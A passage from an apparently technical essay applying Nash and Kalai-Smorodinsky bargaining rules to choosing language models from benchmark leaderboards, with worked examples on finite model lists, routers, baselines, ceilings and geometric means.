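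That saving could be large. Trying five values for each relative weight on QM9's 11 tasks would take almost ten million training runs, although nobody would search that way in practice. But Nash-MTL also adds training time. On MT10 it took more than five times as long per episode as the plain shared model, so a fair comparison would train the weighted sum five times with different weights and keep the best result.

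## Choosing from a finite list of finished models

Training can adjust a predictor by small amounts, but a leaderboard is a list of separate points. The classical bargaining theorems need a convex feasible set, which is one that contains every mixture of its options. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* traces this assumption to two others, that people judge gambles by expected utility and that they can agree to hold a lottery. Someone who will install one model and use it for everything has no use for a lottery between two models.

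### What convexity did

The Nash rule always gives exactly one winner on a convex set, but it can produce a tie on a finite list. If the list contains only options with gains of (4, 1) and (1, 4), they tie because both have a product of 4. A convex set containing both would also contain the point halfway between them, (2.5, 2.5), which has a higher product of 6.25. No rule that treats the two objectives equally can break the tie, because swapping the objectives leaves the list unchanged. Nash's symmetry axiom requires the winner in such a problem to have equal gains on both objectives, and neither option meets that requirement.

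If we assume that any available model could be made worse, the set includes an option with equal scores, (1, 1), although it is still not convex. Mariotti reports Greenberg's result that, on such sets, a rule that returns a single option and satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence must be the egalitarian rule. This rule picks (1, 1), even though (4, 1) is better on one objective and no worse on the other. It also compares gains in raw points, which violates affine invariance, so no single-winner rule satisfies all of Nash's axioms on these sets.

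The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has a different difficulty, because its original definition requires exactly equal relative improvements and none of the four models has them. B comes closest, with 0.83, 0.71 and 0.71. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, warn that this definition and the egalitarian one may fail on finite sets. An alternative definition, which maximises the smallest relative improvement, always selects at least one model. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, notes that this alternative agrees with the original Kalai-Smorodinsky definition on convex sets, provided the set also contains everything between the baseline and its options.

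Convexity also guarantees that every Pareto-optimal option wins under some weighted sum. On a finite list, a Pareto-optimal model can lose under every choice of weights. If Quiz is dropped from the running example, the gains on Code and Maths are (70, 10) for A, (50, 20) for B, (40, 28) for C and (66, 14) for D. B is still Pareto-optimal, but the average of C and D is (53, 21), which is better than B on both benchmarks. So for any weights, C or D has a higher weighted sum than B. With Quiz included, B can win, but only if Code's weight is less than about 18% of Quiz's.

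Adjusting weights is therefore an unreliable way to find a balanced model. Changing the exponents in a weighted Nash product doesn't make B win on Code and Maths either, but B does win under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Any Pareto-optimal model with positive gains wins under some weighted max-min rule. Dividing the gains on each objective by that model's own gain gives it 1 on every objective, and any model on the list with different scores gets less than 1 on at least one.

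### Theorems for lists

*Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 1998) recovers Nash's theorem by letting a rule return several winners. It keeps affine invariance, requires only weak Pareto optimality, and changes the other two axioms as follows.

| Axiom | Single winner | Several winners allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If the objectives are interchangeable, the winner has equal scores | If the objectives are interchangeable, exchanging a winner's scores gives another winner |
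| Independence | If the winner stays on a shortened list, it still wins | If any winners stay on a shortened list, they are exactly its winners |

On finite lists, the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies these four axioms, and the proof for two objectives is short and uses no mixtures. The options (8, 1) and (2, 4) have the same product. Doubling every score on the second objective turns them into (8, 2) and (2, 8), which are mirror images, so they tie by symmetry. By affine invariance, the original pair ties too. A third option, (1, 3), has a smaller product and is worse than (2, 4) on both objectives, so weak Pareto optimality rules it out. Independence then makes the other two joint winners of the three-option list. Removing (2, 4) leaves (8, 1) as the only winner, so the option with the larger product wins.

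Without the symmetry requirement, the rules maximise weighted products, as in the classical theory, but may also choose among tied options. *WPO, COV and IIA bargaining solutions* describes all these rules on finite sets and shows that continuity prevents any real choice among ties. *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Qin, Tan and Wong, 2023) studies rules that must return one winner on certain non-convex sets. These rules maximise one weighted product, break ties with a second set of weights, and continue with further sets if ties remain.

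With real scores, exact ties are rare but near-ties are fairly common. If Maths has 100 questions, one more wrong answer from D would reduce its product from 51,744 to 48,048 and put B first. A cautious evaluator might report both B and D as winners.

*Fair Bargains* also gives an argument for the Nash rule that avoids the disputed independence axiom. Suppose there is a true exchange rate between the objectives, but nobody knows it. With scores converted at that rate, choosing one option would be hard to defend if another were better after its scores were swapped among the objectives. Mariotti proved that only the Nash rule, or a selection from its winners, always avoids such choices and does not depend on the units. The theorem also holds for finite lists.

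The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice, B, fails this test. If a Code point is worth 0.77 Quiz points and a Maths point 2.77, the gains from largest to smallest are 56.0, 50.8 and 38.8 for D, and 55.4, 50.0 and 38.5 for B. D is ahead in every position, and no exchange rates would put B ahead in every position, because B has the smaller product of gains. The argument is persuasive when the gains go to people, since it shouldn't matter who receives which gain. It is weaker for benchmarks, because a user may have good reasons to care which benchmark has the low score.

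Tanaka and Nagahisa (2002), in *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, proved a similar theorem for the max-min form of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, keeping all ties. They use symmetry, affine invariance, continuity, independence between lists with the same ideal point, and a new monotonicity axiom, which they needed because the rule violates the original one on finite lists. In an example from their Japanese version, *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化* (2002), the available gains are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2), and the rule picks (1, 2). If (1.5, 1.5) is added, both ceilings stay at 3 but the rule picks the new option instead, so the second objective falls from 2 to 1.5. This could not happen on a convex set, because (1.5, 1.5) would already have been available as a mixture of (3, 0) and (0, 3).

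The new axiom concerns the winners' lowest score on each objective. If the list grows, the ceilings stay the same, and some option on the longer list exceeds all of those lowest scores, then the lowest scores among the new winners must all be higher than before. In the example, (1.5, 1.5) exceeds (1, 2) on only the first objective, so the axiom doesn't apply.

No rule satisfies both these five axioms and full Pareto optimality, because of continuity. The fifth model from earlier ties with B, although it scores one more point on Maths. A version of B with slightly higher Code and Maths scores would beat the fifth model. As those improvements shrink to zero, continuity requires B itself to remain a winner, even though the fifth model is at least as good on every benchmark. In practice, it seems better to give up continuity here and discard B.

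*Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2004) compares three rules on sets that need not be convex but must contain everything between the baseline and each of their options. In the table, "equal scores" means that a winner must score the same on every objective whenever the objectives are interchangeable.

| Rule | Full independence | Affine invariance | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
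| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| Egalitarian | yes | no | yes |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | no | yes | yes |

No rule can have all three properties together with weak Pareto optimality, because full independence and equal scores already leave only the egalitarian rule. On a list such as (4, 1) and (1, 4), no rule can guarantee equal scores. The Nash axioms therefore lose the least when applied to finite lists. This modestly favours the Nash rule, but it does not help a user who needs adequate performance on every benchmark.

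Nakamura shows that if independence applies only when the ceilings stay the same, and the other standard axioms hold, a rule must compare weighted products of relative improvements, but the weights may differ from option to option. Equal weights give the Nash rule, and putting all the weight on each option's worst objective gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

### Mixtures and routers

A user can sometimes restore the missing mixtures by sending each query at random to one of two models, which over many queries gives the average of their scores. The next table compares mixtures of C and D with the best single models and with a router, a program that chooses a model for each query. Here the router chooses A for Quiz and Code and C for Maths.

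| Option | Gains (Quiz, Code, Maths) | Product of gains | Smallest relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | 56, 66, 14 | 51,744 | 0.50 |
| B alone | 50, 50, 20 | 50,000 | 0.71 |
| 31% C, 69% D | 51.0, 57.9, 18.4 | 54,236 | 0.66 |
| 50% C, 50% D | 48, 53, 21 | 53,424 | 0.75 |
| 51% C, 49% D | 47.9, 52.8, 21.1 | 53,354 | 0.75 |
| Router, always right | 60, 70, 28 | 117,600 | 1.00 |
| Router, wrong one time in five | 56, 64, 24.4 | 87,450 | 0.87 |

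The even mixture beats every single model under both rules. The best mixture of all four models sends 31% of queries to C and the rest to D under the Nash rule, and 51% to C and the rest to D under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Neither mixture uses B, and they differ only in their proportions of C and D, whereas the two rules selected different models, D and B, from the list.

The perfect router reaches the ceiling on every benchmark, so any Pareto-optimal rule must choose it and the conflict between the three benchmarks disappears. Even a router that sends a fifth of its queries to the wrong model does much better than a random mixture, if its mistakes are unrelated to query difficulty. So when the type of query is easy to recognise, there is little reason to choose a model at random.

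Random mixing makes most sense when a user has many queries, cares about average performance, can run both models, and cannot tell which model suits a query. Someone with a single important question gets an answer from either C or D, and a good average score does not help them much if that model answers badly. The objective also has to be an average over queries, like accuracy or running cost but unlike an Elo rating. If one model has the same Elo rating as an opponent and another is rated 400 points higher, they win 50% and 91% of comparisons against it. An even mixture of the two wins about 70%, which corresponds to a lead of about 150 points, whereas averaging their leads gives 200.

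Routing removes the conflict between Quiz, Code and Maths because each consists of different queries. Cost and accuracy both apply to every query, so a router cannot completely remove the conflict between them. It can save money by sending easy queries to a cheap model, but if only an expensive model can answer a query, the user has to pay for that model or accept a wrong answer.

### One winner or a full ranking

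A bargaining rule only picks a winner, but the Nash rule can easily be extended to rank every model on a leaderboard, because each model's product of gains doesn't depend on the other models. Sorting by this product gives the order D, B, C, A. The ratio between two models' products doesn't depend on units, and we can use it to work out how much larger one model's gains would have to be to tie with the other. For example, A would tie with D if all of A's gains were about 7% larger.

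Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, gave this ranking its own axioms. They assumed that a society must rank a set of alternatives, one of which, the origin, is among the worst for everyone. They proved that ranking by the product of gains over the origin is the only method that satisfies their axioms. Denicolo and Mariotti (2000), in *Nash bargaining theory, nonconvex problems and social welfare orderings*, later used the ranking behind a rule to prove, by a single method, several theorems about the rule's choices.

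Guessing is not quite an origin in this sense, since a model can do worse than guessing. As before, the product makes sense only for models that score at or above the baseline on every benchmark. It is also zero for any model that only matches the baseline on some benchmark, so model E, the Maths specialist from earlier, ties with pure guessing.

Other rules need not come from any fixed ranking. In *Rationality and Solutions to Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, Xu and Yoshihara (2011) considered rules that are Pareto-optimal, keep every objective above the baseline, ignore units and are continuous in a weak sense. They showed, again for sets that contain everything between the baseline and their options, that such a rule comes from a fixed ranking only if it is a weighted Nash rule. Part of the reason is that if units don't matter, we can choose them so that the second of two models has a gain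 of 1 on every objective. The ranking of the two can then depend only on the ratios between their gains, and continuity leads to a weighted product.

If the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule takes its ceilings from the best scores on the list, the order of the models depends on which models are present, so no fixed ranking can produce the rule's choices. With all four present, ordering them by smallest relative improvement gives B, C, D, A, so B wins. When the list contains only B and C, the Quiz and Code ceilings fall to B's scores. C's smallest relative improvement is then 0.80 and B's is 0.71, so C wins. C also wins when paired with only A or only D.

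One way to turn such a rule into a ranking is to pick the winner, remove it and repeat. The table shows the result for the four models.

| Place | Model picked | Smallest relative improvement when picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.71 |
| 2 | C | 0.57 |
| 3 | D | 0.93 |
| 4 | A | 1.00 |

The last two models have the highest figures because the Maths ceiling falls once C is removed, so figures for different places in the ranking can't be compared. The order also depends on whether the procedure removes the best or the worst model each time. Removing the worst eliminates A and then D, and C then ranks above B.

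Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, repeated picking can contradict the order of the models in the first round. Suppose three models have gains of (60, 100), (70, 50) and (100, 40) on two benchmarks. Their smallest relative improvements are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Removing the first model lowers the ceiling on the second benchmark from 100 to 50, and the third model then beats the second by 0.8 to 0.7. Under the Nash rule, repeated picking always reproduces the ranking by products, because independence prevents a removed model from affecting the order of the rest. Fixing the ceilings in advance also preserves the first-round order under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Xu and Yoshihara's 2011 theorem does not rule out fixed ceilings, because it covers only rules that use just the feasible set and the baseline.

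A ranking of single models is also a poor guide for someone who can use two. D and B are at the top of the Nash ranking, but a perfect router between them would have gains of only 56, 66 and 20. The best pair for a router is A and C, which are the bottom two in that ranking.

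## Choosing the baseline and the ceiling

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules work regardless of units only because they measure gains from a baseline. An analyst has to choose that baseline, and several reasonable choices lead to different winners.

The next table gives each model's product of gains under six baselines, including invented scores for untrained people and for two earlier models, P and Q. A dash means the model scores below the baseline on at least one benchmark. The last column uses the best listed scores as ceilings.

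| Baseline (Quiz, Code, Maths) | A | B | C | D | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0, 0) | 59,500 | 75,000 | 72,800 | 74,844 | B | B |
| Guessing (25, 0, 0) | 42,000 | 50,000 | 44,800 | 51,744 | D | B |
| Weakest listed score (65, 40, 10) | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,664 | D | B |
| Untrained people (60, 10, 5) | 7,500 | 9,000 | 3,450 | 10,584 | D | B |
| Earlier model P (70, 45, 2) | 3,000 | 450 | – | 2,772 | A | D |
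| Earlier model Q (50, 20, 18) | – | 1,500 | 3,000 | – | C | C |

Each of the four models wins under the Nash rule for at least one baseline, because a higher baseline on one benchmark favours the models that do well on it. B's Code and Maths gains multiply to 1,000 and D's to 924, so B is 8.2% ahead on those two benchmarks. With a Quiz baseline of zero, D's Quiz gain is 81 and B's is 75. D's gain is 8% larger, which is slightly less than B's lead, so B wins very narrowly. With a Quiz baseline of 25, the gains are 56 and 50, so D's is 12% larger and D wins. The winner changes when the Quiz baseline passes about 2 points.

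### What each baseline means

Zero, the score of a model that gets nothing right, is a convenient baseline because no model can fall below it, but on Quiz it credits every model with the 25 points that guessing would earn. Some objectives, such as Elo rating, have no meaningful zero. Adding 1,000 to every Elo rating doesn't change any prediction about which model people will prefer, but it changes the ratios between ratings and so can change which model has the largest product. For running cost, zero is the ceiling, and a natural baseline is the most that the user would pay.

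A model that knows nothing about the subject would get the score expected from random guessing. For classification, Han and colleagues suggest a similar default of always giving the most common answer. If some options are correct more often than others, this default scores higher than random guessing and is a stricter baseline.

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard corrected its scores for guessing. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the formula, which is relative improvement with random guessing as the baseline and a perfect score as the ceiling. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, 60% correct becomes (60 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 46.7%. The leaderboard set any score below guessing to zero, then averaged the scores across the six benchmarks.

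Subtracting the guessing score does not change a ranking by averages, but dividing by the smaller range that remains can, because a GPQA point then counts a third more than a point on a test with no guessing score. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes the correction as a change of weights and gives an example with two models, here called X and Y. On a test with free answers, X scores 0 and Y scores 10. On a test with two options per question, X scores 52 and Y scores 40. X has the higher raw average, 26 against 25, but after the correction Y's is higher, 5 against 2.

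Y takes the lead only because the leaderboard treats its 40 on the two-option test as 50. Without that cut-off, Y would have −20 on that test and an average of −5. The change of weights does not explain the reversal, because it gives more weight to the two-option test, where X did better. Whether the cut-off is fair depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions, a score of 40 could be bad luck. With 1,000, it is more than six standard errors below guessing, so something else is probably wrong, such as answers in a format that the marking program cannot read.

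The cut-off would be harsher under the Nash rule, because a gain of zero on any one benchmark makes the whole product zero. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions scores 25 or less slightly more than half the time, so whether its product is zero would depend on luck.

Even the guessing score can be hard to get right. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, supposedly offers ten options per question, so the leaderboard used a baseline of 10%. A user pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* (ekurtic) that about 17% of the questions have only three to nine options, which puts the true guessing score between 10.2% and 14%. The leaderboard's staff agreed, but later closed the discussion for inactivity.

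Setting the baseline at the weakest listed score on each benchmark needs no outside information, and no listed model can fall below it. But the weakest model on each benchmark has a gain of zero there, so the Nash rule can't pick it however well it does elsewhere. In the running example, this rules out A, which has the highest average, and C, which is the best at Maths. With many benchmarks and few models, every model could be the weakest somewhere, and then all the products would be zero. The baseline of 65, 40 and 10 also matches no actual model, so nobody has to accept those scores.

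A human baseline is easy to explain, but people can be very good at one task and poor at the next. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, list human scores for SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. DeBERTa, the leading model at the time, beat humans on the official average by 90.3 to 89.8 but scored below them on seven of the ten parts. Humans scored 100 on two parts, so no model could score above a human baseline on those. The human scores also came from different procedures, some from the original datasets and others from paid online workers.

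The model a user already has is the closest match to Nash's disagreement point, because the user keeps it if no new model is good enough. But it isn't obvious that the user should reject every model that does worse on some benchmark. Using P as the baseline rules out C, which scores 5 points lower on both Quiz and Code, even though C scores 28 on Maths and P scores 2. Many users would accept that trade-off. This baseline is also a problem for a public leaderboard, because its readers use different models and would need different rankings.

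### The geometric mean

With a zero baseline, the Nash product is simply the product of the scores. The geometric mean of $m$ scores is the $m$-th root of that product,

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} x_i\right)^{1/m},$$

and taking a root doesn't change the order. So anyone who ranks models by the geometric mean of their scores is using the Nash rule with zero as the baseline. The means are 42.17 for B, 42.14 for D, 41.8 for C and 39.0 for A.

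Computer engineers have argued about this mean for forty years. They often divide a machine's result on each test program by a reference machine's result and then average the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them. The same problem arises with A and C. With A as the reference, C's ratios are 0.76, 0.57 and 2.80, which average 1.38, so C looks 38% better. With C as the reference, A's ratios are 1.31, 1.75 and 0.36, which average 1.14, so A looks 14% better. The geometric mean puts C 7% ahead whichever model is the reference.

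Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith judged a computer by how long it takes to finish its work. In one example, Computer 1 needs 1 second for one program and 1,000 for another, while Computer 2 needs 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, but Computer 1 takes 1,001 seconds in total and Computer 2 takes 110.

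Smith also used an example from Fleming and Wallace against them. The first program makes up 60% of the workload and the second 40%.

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for first program | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time for second program | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Y is slowest by the arithmetic mean of the times and fastest by the geometric mean. Smith acknowledges that Fleming and Wallace also recommended adding raw times, so part of the dispute is about when to normalise.

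Later writers have mostly moved to choosing a summary based on what the user wants to know. Amaral (2024), in *Effective Communication of Scientific Results*, gives an invented example in which averaging one set of ratios makes a new system look 2.6 times faster than the old one, while averaging the inverse ratios makes it look 2.6 times slower. The two systems are equal by geometric mean, and the new one is 1.6 times faster by total time. Amaral recommends the geometric mean for comparing the delay on each program and total time for comparing throughput, but warns that the geometric mean has no simple interpretation and can mislead.

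Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, generalises this into a rule that the geometric mean is appropriate if relative changes matter equally on every test, and an arithmetic or harmonic mean if absolute changes do. In SPEC, a widely used set of test programs, one program takes 503 seconds on a certain machine and another takes 113, but nobody thinks the first is 4.5 times as important, which favours the geometric mean. Smith's criticism assumes that the programs run one after another in known proportions, so that adding their times makes sense. Nematallah also points out that the reference machine is unnecessary, because it cancels out when you compare two machines using the geometric mean.

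Smith's objection applies to language models when the user knows the mix of queries. If 60% of queries are like Quiz and 40% are like Code, a weighted arithmetic mean estimates the share of correct answers, so bargaining is unnecessary. The geometric mean makes more sense when no such common unit exists. Even then, it treats a rise from 1% to 2% as equal to a rise from 50% to 100%, which is hard to defend when a score of 1% may be mostly luck.

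Rescaling a benchmark doesn't change how models rank by geometric mean, but moving its zero can. Correcting Quiz for guessing changes the top-ranked model from B to D. Switching from scores to error rates makes A the winner, with the lowest product of error rates at 40,500. D has the next lowest, at 55,556.

The case for this mean is strongest when a quantity has a real zero but an arbitrary scale. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses it to average the energy that models consume on seven benchmarks, but uses the arithmetic mean for their scores. Doubling the number of questions in one benchmark roughly doubles every model's energy use there, which leaves the ranking under this mean unchanged. The choice made little difference in that study, since the rank correlation with the sum of the energies was at least 0.985.

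### What a single zero does

One zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Scores of 1, 1 and 0, for example, have an average of two thirds but a geometric mean of 0. Sometimes this is intended. *Judging the Justification* (2026) scores the reasoning of AI judges on several requirements and uses the geometric mean so that a judge cannot make up for failing one of them. *When Agents Fail* compares the software through which models use tools, using an index that a single zero likewise reduces to zero.

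For a leaderboard of general ability this is usually too severe, so some evaluators set a minimum. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) rescales each measure so that the worst organisation gets 0 and the best gets 1, then replaces zeros with $10^{-9}$. This keeps the logarithm defined but hardly softens the penalty, because an organisation with the best result on two measures and the worst on the third still gets only 0.001. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum of 0.05 to grade videos made by AI agents, which would give the same organisation 0.37. The minimum therefore helps determine how much a gain on one objective can offset a loss on another, and it needs as much justification as a baseline.

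VAHBench's total is in effect a weighted Nash product. The exponent on video completeness is four times that of each of the other four parts. Complete failure on one of those four parts cuts the total by just over half, while the same failure on video completeness leaves at most 5 points out of 100.

A missing score is easy to mistake for a zero. In Shavrina and Malykh's table for XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, 0.00001 replaces the missing human score for one of the four types of task. The human geometric mean of 93.2 excludes this entry, and including it would give 1.7. Some measures, such as the Matthews correlation used in SuperGLUE, can also be negative, and then a geometric mean may not exist.

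Shavrina and Malykh's main result was that the geometric mean moves humans from third place to first on SuperGLUE. Judging by their own figures, though, the move seems to come from including two diagnostic parts. The official average covers only the other eight, whereas their geometric mean covers all ten.

| Parts included | Mean | DeBERTa | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Arithmetic | 90.3 | 89.8 |
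| Eight | Geometric | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| Ten | Arithmetic | 88.3 | 89.4 |
| Ten | Geometric | 87.6 | 88.7 |

With either mean, DeBERTa ranks above humans when eight parts are included and below them when ten are, so their order depends on which parts are included, not on which mean is used.

*ATLAS* (2026) also found that the choice of mean had little effect. It ranked 26 models on tests with long inputs using the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. The rankings had correlations of at least 0.995, and no model moved by more than three places. The harmonic mean penalises weak scores even more than the geometric mean does. For scores of 90, 90 and 30, the harmonic mean is 54 (the paper incorrectly gives 50.6), while the arithmetic mean is 70. But the choice of mean affects many places in the ranking only when such uneven models are common, as they are in the running example.

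### Choosing the ceiling

The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice also depends on the ceiling. The table shows each model's smallest relative improvement with guessing as the baseline. The expert's scores are invented, and the last row assumes that the answer key is wrong for 8 of every 100 questions.

| Ceiling (Quiz, Code, Maths) | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best listed score (85, 70, 28) | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.50 | B |
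| Human expert (90, 85, 60) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.23 | C |
| Perfect score (100, 100, 100) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 | C |
| Perfect score, less faulty questions (92, 92, 92) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.15 | C |

With the other two ceilings at the best listed scores, the rule picks C instead of B once the Maths ceiling rises above 35. If all three ceilings are perfect scores, Maths has the lowest relative improvement for all four models, so the rule picks the model with the highest Maths score. This will happen whenever one benchmark is much harder than the rest, and it undermines the idea of a balanced choice.

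The best listed score avoids this by measuring what current models can do, but the ceiling can move when a new model joins the list. Because some model has reached this score, it is closer to the ideal point in bargaining theory than a perfect score that nobody knows how to reach.

Human expert scores give a fixed ceiling with a clear meaning, and for GPQA the scores of laypeople give a natural baseline. Its questions are meant to be hard for laypeople but relatively easy for experts in the field, so one could measure how far a model has come from the lay score to the expert score. But models overtake people. DeBERTa was already above the human score on three parts of SuperGLUE in 2021, and Hugging Face gave human-level scores on older benchmarks as a reason for replacing them. A model that passes the ceiling has a relative improvement above 1. This does no harm when the rule uses only the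 smallest value, but in an average it can make up for weak results elsewhere.

Faulty questions lower the score that a model with perfect knowledge would get. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, of which 8 are unanswerable. Such a model would get 92 right and guess 2 of the others correctly on average, for an expected score of 94. If the answer key is instead wrong on those 8 questions, the expected score is 92. A model that scores 90 has a relative improvement of 0.87 if the ceiling is 100, 0.94 if it is 94 and 0.97 if it is 92. The ceiling makes little difference for a model that scores 30, so the correction matters mainly on benchmarks that are nearly solved. A score well above the corrected ceiling suggests that the model has memorised the wrong answers.

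### Little room between baseline and ceiling

As in training, a small distance from baseline to ceiling magnifies noise. Suppose a benchmark has 400 four-option questions and the best model on the list scores 27. Guessing scores 25, so the distance from baseline to ceiling is 2 points. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so two equally good models could easily end up with relative improvements of 0 and 1.

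When Hugging Face introduced GPQA to its leaderboard, most models scored near chance. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 28.7% of the questions correctly, less than 4 points above guessing, so its score was 4.92 after correcting for guessing.

Using a perfect score as the ceiling doesn't stop the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule from choosing by the same noisy differences. Because 2.2 points are only 0.03 of the distance from 25 to 100, every model has a relative improvement of 0.03 or less on this benchmark. This is almost certainly each model's lowest relative improvement, so it still determines the choice. The Nash rule has the same weakness, because it compares only the ratios between gains.

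More questions would help, but it might take a great many. Han and colleagues' error bound applies only if the estimation error is less than a quarter of the smallest distance from baseline to ceiling. Here that distance is 2 points, so the error must be less than half a point, and reducing even the standard error to that level would take 7,500 questions. Leaving a benchmark out until some models score clearly above chance is usually more practical. The same problem occurs when a benchmark is nearly solved and the baseline is a recent model, since a baseline of 95 and a ceiling of 97 are also only 2 points apart.

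### Other ways of scaling scores

Most common scaling methods amount to choosing a baseline and a unit. For each of six such methods, the table shows which of the four models has the highest average and which has the highest minimum.

| Scaling | Baseline | Unit | Highest average | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the best score | Zero | Best listed score | D | B |
| Correction for guessing | Guessing | Distance from guessing to a perfect score | A | C |
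| Relative change from P | P's score | P's score | C | A |
| Relative error reduction from P | P's score | P's error | A | D |
| Min-max scaling | Weakest listed score | Distance from weakest to best | A | B |
| Standard deviation | Average listed score | Standard deviation of the listed scores | A | B |

The rule for combining the scaled scores determines which part of the scaling matters. An average depends only on the units, the Nash product depends only on the baselines, and the smallest scaled score depends on both.

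The two methods that use P rank C first or last, depending on the unit. P scores 2 on Maths, so C's 26-point gain there is a relative change of 1,300%. This gives C the highest average, although it is worse than P on both other benchmarks. Dividing by P's error of 98 instead makes the same gain 27%, and C comes last. Navon and colleagues' comparison of shared and separate networks also divides by the baseline's error, in their case that of the separate network. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which improves language models' results by optimising written skills, reports an average relative gain of 36.1% over direct prompting across 19 pairs of models and benchmarks. It warns that a pair with a small baseline score can account for much of such an average.

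Min-max scaling uses the weakest listed score as the baseline and the best as the ceiling, so the option with the highest minimum scaled score is exactly the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice for those reference points. If all models have the same score, the formula divides zero by zero, and Wong and colleagues give every model 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation is less sensitive to one extreme model, but it puts the baseline at the average. Some models always fall below the average, so the Nash rule would exclude many reasonable choices. Using ranks avoids choosing a unit but loses the sizes of the differences.

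### Deriving the baseline from the problem

Some economists have tried to do without a given baseline. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, considers two roommates who must agree on rules for cleaning, cooking and guests. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together, but the problem doesn't specify how. Conley, McLean and Wilkie had earlier used a formula to derive a reference point from the set of options, but many formulas are possible, and the solution depends on which one the analyst picks.

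Vartiainen instead chooses the solution $s$ and the reference outcome $r$ together, both from the set of available options. They are the pair with the largest product

$$(s_1-r_1)(s_2-r_2),$$

where $s$ is at least as good as $r$ for both players. Given $r$, the solution is the ordinary Nash choice. Given $s$, the reference outcome is the Nash choice in the same problem turned upside down. For two players and convex sets, Vartiainen proved that this is the only method that satisfies suitably extended versions of Nash's four axioms. The proof encloses the feasible set in a symmetric rectangle that touches it at both $s$ and $r$, much as Nash's proof encloses it in a square.

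The method does not work well on a list of models. All four models in the running example are Pareto-optimal, so none beats another on every benchmark and no suitable pair exists. Adding a slightly worse copy of B, with scores of 74, 49 and 19, creates one pair with positive gains. The product formula, extended to three benchmarks, then picks B with a product of 1. Adding P as well makes A win, with P as its reference outcome and a product of 3,000. The result depends on which inferior models are on the list, even though nobody would choose any of them.

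Vartiainen also describes a version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule that needs no given baseline. It draws a line from the vector of worst available scores to the vector of best ones and takes the highest available point on that line. The max-min form of this rule works on a list of models even when all of them are Pareto-optimal. It is the same as min-max scaling the scores and choosing the model whose lowest scaled score is highest, so it picks B from the four models.

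## Ranks and latent ability scales when score differences have no fixed meaning

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices stay the same under any affine rescaling, but they can change when a new way of marking changes the scale nonlinearly. Suppose the Maths examiners group their questions into pairs and give a mark only when both answers are right. If all the questions are equally hard and a model's successes are independent, a model that solved 28% of the questions now earns 28% of 28%, or about 8%. In effect, the new marking squares every Maths gain. The four models are unchanged and keep their order on Maths, but both rules now choose C.

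| Change to the Maths gains | Nash choice | Kalai-Smorodinsky choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cube root | A | D |
| Square root | D | B |
| None | D | B |
| Square | C | C |

Raising the gains to the power 1.2 makes B the Nash choice, so any of the four models can win under the Nash rule without changing the order of the scores. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, squaring the gains lowers B's relative improvement on Maths from 0.71 to 0.51, below C's lowest figure of 0.57.

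### Ten points near 20% and ten points near 90%

Ten extra points on a benchmark always mean the same number of extra correct answers, but how much those answers help depends on what the user does with the model. The next table gives the chance of success in three uses, again assuming successes are independent.

| Use | Score rises from 20% to 30% | Score rises from 85% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20% to 30% | 85% to 95% |
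| Three tries, when the user can recognise a right answer | 49% to 66% | 99.7% to 99.99% |
| Ten steps in a row, all of which must be right | Almost 0% in both cases | 20% to 60% |

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) draws a similar contrast between an autopilot, where only the last fraction of a percent may matter, and scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate at all might be transformative. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, where each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature.

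The argument separates two links, one from the score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions, and one from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at maths. Both links can be imprecise and the scores can still rank people correctly. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first person is 50% better, because scores show how much better someone is only if both links are close to exact.

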